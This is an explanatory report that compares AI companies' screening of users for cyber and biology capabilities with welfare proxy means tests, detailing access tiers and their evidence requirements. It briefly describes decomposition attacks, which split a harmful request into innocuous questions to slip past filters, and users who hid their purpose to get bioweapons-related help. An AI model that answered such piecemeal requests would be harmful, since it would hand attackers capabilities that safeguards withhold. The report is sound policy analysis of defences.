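# Screening users for access to dangerous AI capabilities: lessons from welfare targeting

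## What access screening and proxy means tests have in common

Access screening means checking who a customer is before letting them use an AI model for work that could do serious damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such checks for computer security, and the same need arises in biology. Welfare agencies have long faced a similar problem. They want to pay poor households but cannot observe poverty directly, so they rely on traits that are partly correlated with it, such as housing and schooling. Economists have measured how often this method misclassifies households.

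In a proxy means test, an official visits a village household and records what the roof is made of, what the family cooks with, how many children live there and how much schooling their mother had. A formula turns the answers into a score, and the family receives a regular payment if the score is low enough. The official doesn't learn what the family actually spends, since hardly anyone in the village has a payslip.

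Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. A small firm of testers might apply to an AI company for access to a model that will write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. If the firm has no industry accreditation, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. This evidence doesn't show whether someone at the firm would use an exploit to rob a bank.

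The welfare official and the reviewer of AI access both judge by a proxy, an observable trait that stands in for one they cannot observe. The welfare studies concern cash transfers, so applying their findings to AI access is an inference that holds only where the two problems have the same structure.

### Dual use, access tiers and identity checks

A dual-use capability helps defenders or researchers and also people who intend harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come in identical wording from a programmer who will patch them or an intruder looking for a way in. In biology, knowing how a virus spreads would help both a vaccine laboratory and a group planning an attack.

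Refusing all such requests leaves defenders without help, while answering them all also helps attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's middle course, which is to restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses. The paper defines misuse as a person deliberately using the system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. Whether a request counts as misuse therefore depends on the user's intent, which the text of the request may not reveal.

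Companies implement the middle course with access tiers, which determine which models a user can reach and which requests the company blocks. Anthropic has three cyber tiers above its ordinary service. The lowest allows malware analysis, the middle one allows exploit development, and the highest allows authorised testing of systems such as power grids.

To decide who belongs in which tier, companies have borrowed know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to establish who their customers are and what they do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents KYC and identity verification as objective criteria that keep the company from choosing users arbitrarily. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and a KYC identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys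 for trusted cyber access*. An identity check confirms that applicants are who they claim to be and gives the company someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't establish what they will do. OpenAI therefore also asks about professional use in *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for businesses and security practitioners, where it states that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

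### How officials build and score a proxy means test

A proxy means test (PMT) uses a formula to predict a household's living standard from observable traits, and the household qualifies if the prediction falls below a cut-off. *Targeting the Poorest* (Kidd and Wylde, 2011) traces the method to Chile. It appeals to governments in countries where most people work informally and their earnings go unrecorded.

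Building a proxy means test starts with a survey. Interviewers ask a sample of households, often 2,000 to 10,000, what they consume, and record many other facts about the people, the house and its contents. Analysts then divide each household's total consumption by the number of people who live there, sometimes counting a child as half an adult.

Next comes a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights with which a set of traits best predicts some quantity. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, write the model in this form:

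y = α + βx + ε

Here y is the household's consumption per person, usually as a logarithm, and x is the list of traits. β holds a weight for each trait, α is a constant, and ε is the part of y that the traits don't explain. Analysts choose α and β to minimize the sum of squared errors across the sample. They usually keep 10 to 30 traits that predict consumption well and that a visitor can check quickly.

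Scoring uses only the fitted part of the equation, ŷ = α̂ + β̂x. An enumerator records the traits of a household outside the original sample, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. The household qualifies if the total falls below the cut-off. The score omits ε because nobody has measured this household's consumption, so two families with the same roof, stove and schooling get the same score even if one has just lost its only wage.

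*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), gives a few illustrative weights, enough to score an invented household. The household's main caretaker is 40 and left school after the primary grades. The family draws water from an unprotected well, has electric light and cooks with firewood.

| Trait | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker's age | 40 years, at 0.0003 a year | 0.0120 |
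| Caretaker's schooling | Primary | 0 |
| Main source of water | Unprotected well | 0 |
| Lighting | Electricity | 0.1178 |
| Cooking fuel | Firewood | 0 |
| Total | | 0.1298 |

Suppose the cut-off is 0.30, which is also an invented figure. (A real formula would have more traits, plus a constant that doesn't affect anyone's rank because it is the same for everybody.) The household scores 0.13 and gets the transfer. Now a relative in the city gives the family a gas stove. Cooking with gas has a weight of 0.5607, so the total rises to 0.69 and the household no longer qualifies. If the formula predicts the logarithm of consumption, as most do, the stove alone raises predicted consumption by about 75 per cent, though the family's actual spending has barely changed. The weight reflects a tendency for families who cook with gas to be much better off than families who don't, not the price of a stove.

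An AI company's screening resembles the second half of this procedure, in that reviewers collect applicants' traits and compare them with a standard, but it has no equivalent of the first half. No survey can measure malice in a sample of applicants the way it can measure consumption, so nobody can calculate how much weight a certificate deserves. The company has to use judgement to decide which evidence to accept. Some poverty scorecards also rely on judgement, and Brown and colleagues mention versions that simply average their components. A company can learn something from the accounts it later bans, but those belong only to the misusers it caught.

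### Need, credentials and malice

A PMT sorts households into two groups, poor and not poor, but applicants for a dangerous capability fall into three. The first is legitimate users who need it, such as a hospital's security team that has to find out whether an intruder could exploit a flaw in its network. The second is harmless people who don't need it, such as a curious student or a firm that would like the higher tier in case it becomes useful. The third is misusers, who would cause serious harm with the capability or pass it to someone who would.

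The analogy with welfare is weakest for the curious student. When a household that is not poor gets into a cash programme with a fixed budget, it takes money that could have helped a poor household, as Grosh and colleagues point out. A student with access to an exploit-writing model takes almost nothing from the hospital. The student's application does use a reviewer's time, and approving it creates one more account that a thief could steal, but a company seems unlikely to build an elaborate screening system for those reasons alone.

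The companies want to keep out malicious users, but they can test only for need and credentials. Anthropic makes applicants for its highest tier describe the tasks they cannot do in the tier below, which is a test of need. For the middle tier it accepts professional certificates, conference talks or credit for a recently reported vulnerability, depending on the kind of applicant. Someone who needs exploits for their job and has a public record of responsible work is probably less likely to be a criminal than a stranger picked at random, but this correlation is a guess, and neither the job nor the record measures malice.

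*Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers* (Devereux, Masset and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes errors in implementation, where officials fail to apply the programme's rules, from errors by design, where officials apply the rules correctly but the rules select the wrong people. Devereux and colleagues imagine a country that pays a pension to everyone over 60 and to nobody else, where some younger people are poor but no older people are. The programme follows its eligibility rule perfectly, yet when judged by poverty, every pensioner is an inclusion error and every poor person an exclusion error. An AI company could likewise verify every certificate correctly and still admit a certified tester who sells exploits to a gang, while refusing a self-taught researcher who would have reported every flaw she found.

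### Three error rates and their denominators

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Should be included: a poor household, or a legitimate user with a need | A: correct | B: exclusion error |
| Should be left out: a household that is not poor, or a misuser | C: inclusion error | D: correct |

The harmless person without a need has no cell in the table, because a wrong decision about that person costs little either way. The letters give three rates:

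- The exclusion error rate is B ÷ (A + B), the share of those who should be included whom the programme leaves out.
- The inclusion error rate is C divided by everyone admitted. For a cash transfer that means A + C. For AI access the denominator also takes in any harmless people without a need who got through.
- The miss rate is C ÷ (C + D), the share of all misusers who apply and get in.

If a programme has 200 places for 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and picks 100 poor households and 100 others, its exclusion and inclusion error rates are both 50 per cent. Brown and colleagues show that the two rates must match when a programme has exactly as many places as there are poor households, because each poor household it leaves out makes room for one that is not poor. The share of non-poor households that get in, which they call the Type 1 error rate, is much smaller, at 100 out of 800,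 or 12.5 per cent. For such a programme, it equals the exclusion error rate multiplied by H ÷ (1 − H), where H is the share of the population that is poor. The Type 1 error rate is the closest welfare counterpart to the miss rate, but targeting studies report it only occasionally.

AI access has no fixed number of places in this sense, and the rates can differ widely. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 600 are legitimate users with a need, 390 are harmless people without one and 10 are misusers. The company admits 540 of the first group, 255 of the second and 5 of the third. It has wrongly refused 60 of the 600 people with a need, an exclusion error rate of 10 per cent. Only 5 of its 800 approved users are misusers, an inclusion error rate of about 0.6 per cent. The company could truthfully announce that more than 99 per cent of its approved users are honest, even though it admitted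 half the misusers who applied, a miss rate of 50 per cent.

The denominator therefore matters when a welfare figure is applied to access screening. An inclusion error of 50 per cent in a cash programme does not translate into a miss rate of 50 per cent. Readers also cannot rely on the label, because Kidd and Wylde found that writers on targeting use "inclusion error" in several senses and often do not specify which.

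### Where the errors come from

Weak proxies are the most basic source of error. Statisticians measure the strength of a PMT with R-squared, the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains, with 1 being perfect. Kidd and Wylde report values from 0.37 in Indonesia to 0.57 in Sri Lanka. Brown and colleagues add that a standard regression tends to overestimate the living standards of the very poorest, the people a programme is most meant to reach. In access screening, the weak proxy is the certificate or the employer's name. Nobody can calculate its R-squared without a measure of intent, so a company cannot tell whether the proxy predicts intent fairly well or hardly at all.

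Poor administration adds further errors. During a pilot in Pakistan, the organisations that ran the household survey received one day of training. Their enumerators went inside only 31 per cent of the houses, and supervisors had to check as many as 300 questionnaires a day. Similarly, a tired reviewer at an AI company might accept a forged certificate or reject a sound firm over a mismatched name. Anthropic warns applicants about mishaps such as dead links and applications from the wrong account, and says that high demand has slowed its reviews for the middle tier. Even after approval, its automated filters sometimes block work that a user's tier allows.

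Many eligible people never apply. In urban Mexico, 51 per cent of the households eligible for the cash programme Progresa did not register. About a quarter of eligible households had not heard of the registration survey, and up to a further 14 per cent did not know where to go. Devereux and colleagues describe enrolment as three stages, in which a household has to know about the programme, apply, and be accepted, and it controls only whether it applies. Outreach can greatly increase enrolment. South Africa's Child Support Grant reached 9 per cent of eligible children in 2000 and 58 per cent in 2004, mainly because the government ran an enrolment campaign and simplified the procedure. With AI access, an eligible person who does not apply might be a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software and has never heard of the cyber tiers, or who would rather not send an AI company a photograph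 of her passport and face. Such people do not appear in the company's application records, so a count of wrongly refused applicants will understate the exclusion error.

The last source of error is outdated information. Only 7 per cent of the urban Mexican households that were extremely poor in 2002 were still extremely poor in 2007. A household can also lose income when its breadwinner falls ill, but its score stays the same because the roof and the number of children haven't changed. Formulas become outdated too. Brown and colleagues found that one poverty scorecard, available in 59 countries, was released an average of 3.9 years after the survey it was based on. Grosh and colleagues advise retesting a formula and its cut-off after two or three years, because the correlations it relies on change.

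An approved user of an AI model can change jobs, fall out with an employer or lose control of an account. OpenAI's contract terms tie a material breach to intake information that has changed or is no longer accurate, so much depends on the customer's honesty. The capability also changes, which has no close parallel in welfare, because a cash transfer does not become more dangerous after an official approves it. Anthropic's tiers cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models from particular versions onward, so a reviewer's decision to approve a user with one model in mind may later give that user access to a stronger one.

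## How AI companies decide who gets cyber and biology capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough of their rules for an outsider to treat each access programme as a scorecard, a list of traits that a reviewer checks before granting a given level of access. This section describes the rules in force at the start of December 2026, and they change quickly. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application to its Cyber Verification Program within seven business days. By December, it had separate response-time targets for the two lower tiers and none for the highest.

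These scorecards don't add up points the way a proxy means test does. Anthropic mostly uses checklists, where an applicant needs every item on one list or any one item from a set of alternatives. A second certificate won't make up for a missing security control. Completing the checklist doesn't guarantee approval, so the reviewer's judgement still matters. OpenAI names the factors it considers but gives no weights.

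### What approval changes

Without applying for special access, anyone can use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. However, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative and says they block most cyber work.

Approving a user mainly removes refusals. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable will look for vulnerabilities, but its safeguards redirect requests for exploits or penetration testing to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

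OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how trusted access changes the model's responses. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that detects affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

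The user then wants to run the exploit against a live system at a named address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and suggests checking systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group at that time, builds the attack and tests it on the practice server. OpenAI trained this model mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation.

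Nothing in the second request showed that the user had permission to attack that address. The answers differed because of what OpenAI had already established about the customer. Once OpenAI admits a customer to a high tier, it relies heavily on that decision, although it also monitors for misuse and keeps some blocks in place.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic divides the programme into three tiers, all of which include its most capable models.

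| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as flight software, power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
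| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access requires no proof of skill. An individual on a paid plan presents a passport or similar photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, describes their security work and accepts the terms. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff log in with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let its software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the login method must also resist phishing, and the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

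The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. A red team attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. A company with its own red team must show that it takes security seriously as an organisation, for instance with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, or a bug bounty programme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months. It must name the team and its leader, estimate the team's headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide one sign of competence, which can be team members' offensive security certificates, public research or talks, or a redacted test report. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except for proof of an organisation-wide security programme.

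A penetration testing firm can qualify with any one of these in its own name: an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), a recent credit in the CVE catalogue (the public list of known software flaws), or authority to assign CVE numbers. A firm with none of these has to produce the longer set of evidence described earlier, from a year-old business registration to two certified testers. For a small firm, a recent CVE credit is the most valuable item on the scorecard because it replaces all of that evidence.

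Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Designers of proxy means tests also prefer traits that a visitor can verify on the spot. Both may pass over a trait that predicts well in favor of one that is easy to check.

Red Team applicants also attest to a stricter set of security controls, including company-owned devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. Anthropic enforces some of these controls through its developer console, where a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Background checks happen inside the applicant's organisation, so Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for those.

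For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do in the Red Team tier. They also need single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most grid operators need defence rather than permission to attack. Anthropic also moved participants in Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for organisations that secure the most critical software, into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models.

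Anthropic counts every administrator of an organisation's console towards its seat limit, so a bank with ten administrators has at most 65 Red Team seats for everyone else. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The organisation may add only members of the team named in its application. These rules probably reduce diversion, because fewer people have access that they could share or lose.

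Approval covers work on the organisation's own code and systems, plus independent bug bounty research. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished reports. It also accepts them for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

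Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request that states a malicious purpose

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there.

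In October 2026 Anthropic also published five considerations that might make an organisation ineligible:

- Its main business falls outside defence.
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does.
- It operates in a legal environment where someone might divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
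- It doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

The current page omits this list, so an applicant can't tell whether Anthropic still applies all of it. The points about legal environment and customers are unusual for a scorecard because they concern parties other than the applicant. An honest firm could fail on them because of what its government or clients might do.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

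Daybreak is OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, and its access programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers called Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red is for advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. What each tier unlocks depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out:

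| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

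Blue users get the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as users without approval. GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models have looser safeguards for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. Anthropic opens its newest models to every tier and varies what they will do for each, whereas OpenAI has so far kept reduced refusals on its newest models for Red. OpenAI's arrangement partly avoids the problem of a reviewer approving someone for one model and thereby giving them a stronger one. It may be temporary, because OpenAI said in November that it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

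OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the user has it with them when logging in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, and OpenAI rejects two models of key. Anyone who later stops meeting these requirements can lose approval, and must verify their identity again before OpenAI will reconsider them.

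Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it can't approve an account where the programme is unavailable, whatever evidence the applicant provides. Support staff can't override a failed verification.

Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI notes that some may hold it as an exception. An independent researcher at either company can therefore apply for the defensive tier but not for the one meant for penetration testing. An organisation can apply for either Daybreak tier. OpenAI may ask about its cybersecurity capabilities, the work it plans to do and the workspace it will use. OpenAI then considers identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A maintainer of widely used software would presumably do well on that last factor, which measures public benefit and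 has no equivalent in a test of poverty.

Users with Red approval are eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber but not for GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval and a verified security setup. To use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's developer interface, an organisation must connect from an approved internet address. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain its data, the organisation must also set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to any part of Daybreak.

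OpenAI prohibits cyber abuse in both tiers. Its definition includes dual-use activity done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. Its enterprise terms restrict access to the customer's own personnel and bar assistance to sanctioned entities. Customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into a product for others, for which OpenAI has a separate partner programme.

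### Biology programmes

In biology, the companies screen institutions more than individuals, and they publish less about how they choose. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other. A company approved for Anthropic's highest cyber tier is still subject to the ordinary safeguards when it asks about research biology.

OpenAI runs several overlapping programmes. Organisations that want to use its general models for life sciences work apply through a form called *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission, so a vaccine laboratory could more easily explain work on viral proteins than a marketing firm could. Approved uses include drug and vaccine development, public health work, genomics and supervised teaching.

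The contract attached to the form mostly covers insiders. An applicant declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. These terms shift part of the screening to the institution, which knows its staff far better than OpenAI does. OpenAI's checks are also another test of need, since it describes their purpose as telling credible users apart from "actors without a legitimate scientific need".

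OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and how they intend to use the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block material associated with weapons.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, requires a separate application. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes two routes to access that the company opened in May. OpenAI sponsors access for vetted developers who build defensive tools, such as early outbreak detection systems, and it gives access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. Users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic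 Preparedness Innovations, which is using the model to speed up vaccine development. OpenAI could choose these organisations by reputation and mission, much as a welfare agency might hand-pick a few villages for a pilot. That approach may work well for a few dozen famous institutions, but it offers little help in judging an unknown university laboratory.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Anthropic restricts research biology on Fable 5.1 and sends questions about life sciences research and development to its Opus models. Participants in the programme can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards for professional research. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled a first group and planned to expand to the wider life sciences community, but it gave no list of accepted evidence like the one for cyber. At that time, only a set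 of US organisations could use the model. The newer Mythos 5.2 is also open to vetted organisations through the verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Google is harder to compare. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, but they describe a general approach rather than a programme with tiers and an application form.

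### Which proxies bear on intent

The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI collect falls into five groups according to what it can show. Some items could go in more than one group. The last column is a judgement, because neither company has published data on how well any of these traits predicts misuse.

| What the proxy shows | Evidence | Bearing on intent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID, live selfie, business registration, company email domain, institutional affiliation | None directly, but the company knows whom to hold responsible |
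| Competence | Security certificates, accreditation, talks, test reports, credited vulnerability reports | Slight, and mainly from credited reports |
| Need | Description of the work, tasks blocked in a lower tier, a research purpose that fits the institution | Slight, because it removes applicants with no plausible reason |
| Account security | Hardware keys, phishing-resistant login, short-lived API keys, approved internet addresses | None, but it makes theft of access harder |
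| Intent | Background checks, advance authorisation of tests, main business and customers, promises about use | Some, but indirect |

Most of the detailed requirements concern identity, competence and account security. This is understandable, because a reviewer can look up a registration number and software can confirm that a login used a hardware key. But a competent criminal with a passport and a hardware key would satisfy all three. Competence may even increase the risk, because skilled people can do more damage if they misuse these capabilities.

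Identity checks may still deter people from applying for access in order to misuse it, or from misusing it once they have it, because someone who has handed over a passport has more to fear from the police than someone with an anonymous account.

A credited vulnerability report is the most informative of the competence proxies because it shows that someone was able to find a flaw and chose to report it rather than exploit it in secret, at least on that occasion. But the same person could report minor flaws to build a reputation and keep the serious ones secret. When a firm applies, the credit belongs to the firm, so it provides little evidence about the newest of its 75 approved users.

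Background checks are a better guide to intent, since a record of past offences probably predicts future ones to some extent. But they miss anyone who has never been caught, and the applicant's employer decides how thorough they are. Advance authorisation is useful because the system owner's permission distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in. A reviewer who saw the permission for a particular test would know a good deal about whether that test was legitimate, but Anthropic gets only a general confirmation at the application stage that the team obtains such permission. Promises about use are weaker still, because a misuser can make them as easily as anyone else. The ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose doesn't stop people who hide their purpose.

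A user's affiliation can reveal little about what they intend to do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapons work. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, and the researchers tried to hide what their work was for. A scorecard for biology would have counted their credentials in their favour.

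Anthropic found these researchers from what they did with the model. Unlike the other requirements, then, data retention gives the company evidence of how users behave after approval, not just of who they were when they applied. A welfare agency can't easily get such evidence, because it can't watch what a household spends after payments begin. But Anthropic gets this evidence only after the user has had access, and it can be ambiguous. As Tom's Guide points out, a single biology request can look entirely legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project.

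## The case for screening users, widely or narrowly

Supporters of screening agree that an AI company should find out who is asking before its model writes an exploit or helps redesign a virus. They disagree about how many people should pass. Some would admit anyone who can verify their identity and show a legitimate purpose. Others would begin with a short list of institutions that millions of people depend on, and lengthen it slowly. Anthropic argued for the short list and OpenAI for wide verification, a week apart in April 2026.

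### Why the request alone is not enough

A defender and a criminal can send the same request. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a filter that checks only the text of a request will therefore refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones. Adding a claim to be a vaccine researcher doesn't solve this, because anyone can make the same claim.

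Filters are also vulnerable to decomposition attacks, in which a misuser breaks a plainly harmful request into ordinary questions. The model would refuse the full request but answers each question.

Wybitul would have the model refuse these ambiguous requests by default and let users unlock whole categories by verifying themselves. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. ID checks cost less than two dollars per user and are meant mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators.

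For requests that models already refuse, Wybitul considers verification a pure gain for legitimate users, who can accept the refusal as before or prove who they are and get an answer. He says safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. His argument depends mostly on that condition. Among the misusers a blanket refusal would stop, a check stops only those who fail it or never apply, and he has no data on how many that would be.

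Verification inconveniences users when it covers questions that models now answer freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, while Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters developed at Anthropic, wrongly refuse about 0.5 per cent. But the 0.85 per cent is a share of all users' queries, and a virologist would face the check on most of hers.

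The argument is stronger for specialised biology models, which predict or design proteins and genomes instead of holding a conversation. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, these models don't represent intent and can't refuse requests, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model. A developer could leave dangerous data out of the training set, but according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, skilled AI coding agents can retrain a model to recover some of what its developer removed.

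Screening the output works poorly too. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) explains that software can compare a new protein with known pathogens, but this necessarily misses novel designs, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous. The paper concludes that providers who can't tell whether an output is dangerous should screen the user instead.

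### Published criteria and access for anyone who qualifies

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) rated KYC for biology models "particularly promising", partly because it lets a provider trace misuse to individual users. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed KYC as a way to give virologists access to dual-use capabilities, and noted that a provider can revoke access from users who try to get round its safeguards.

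OpenAI made the idea a principle for cybersecurity. In its April 2026 statement on trusted access, it rejected the notion that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria, automated where possible, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones, and it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It reasoned that software is already full of flaws and that attackers are experimenting with AI whatever the companies do. A defender who can't get the model therefore remains exposed. OpenAI also thought the safeguards on its general models were good enough for broad release.

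Published criteria have a practical advantage that OpenAI doesn't state. A three-person firm can gather the evidence it needs if it knows what counts, but it can do little to change a company's private view of who matters.

The most detailed scheme of this kind comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, make the required evidence depend on how dangerous the tool is and on how the user gets it:

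| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

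Providers can screen users of a hosted service less strictly because they run the model on their own computers, where they can watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards on. Someone who has downloaded the full model can remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

Carter and Butchello assign level 3 to, for example, a tool that designs new variants of a virus used in gene therapy. To use the hosted version, a scientist needs a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. To download the model, she must also confirm her identity by video call or government ID and show that she belongs to the scientific community, for instance through publications. At level 4, the developer of a downloadable model would ask about the project, and might check the grant paperwork or call a colleague who knows the plans.

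Carter and Butchello treat fairness as a design requirement. They warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their checks therefore accept a "reasonable explanation" when an applicant lacks the usual evidence, and one of their interviewees wanted a human to make the judgement instead of an automated check. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's preference for automation, because a rule that software can apply to everyone is consistent but can't take an applicant's explanation into account.

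### Institutions that vouch for their staff

Feldman and colleagues also begin from KYC, but they would admit far fewer people. They propose three layers:

1. A researcher applies through her university, company or hospital, which confirms who she is and vouches for the proposed use. The provider keeps a list of institutions whose word it accepts.
2. Software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and flags any that look dangerous.
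3. The provider watches for patterns over time that don't fit the researcher's stated purpose.

The second and third layers depend on the purpose the user declared at the start. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer sees the flag, checks the declared purpose and lets the work go on. The same sequences from someone who said they were studying mitochondria would lead to a closer investigation. Giving a false purpose is therefore risky for the user, which may be the best reason to collect statements of purpose. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar for dual-use models in general, where users would state their intended use and the company would review it as universities review risky experiments.

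Banks mostly serve anyone who isn't on a sanctions list or otherwise suspect. Feldman and colleagues adopt these lists, praising them as objective criteria that replace subjective judgements of trustworthiness. But they also require an institution to vouch for each user, so access is denied by default. An independent researcher can get access only if an institution sponsors her, and Feldman and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to sponsor as a further sign of risk. They see little reason for people outside institutions to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic pathogen.

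This is easier to defend in biology than in computer security. A protein design is useless until someone makes and tests it in a laboratory, so a biologist without an institution loses less when a provider turns her away. A volunteer who maintains widely used software loses more, because he needs only a laptop to do his work.

The vouching scheme that Feldman and colleagues propose works best against lone actors. They acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution, and that a genuine employee could misuse the tool slowly and carefully enough to escape notice.

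*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that measures which biology questions a model refuses, supports verifying users, but with limits. It recommends giving some restricted material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It also recommends that models refuse another category to everyone except researchers who test the safeguards, and that restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens apply even to verified users. As of July 2026, nobody had systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity.

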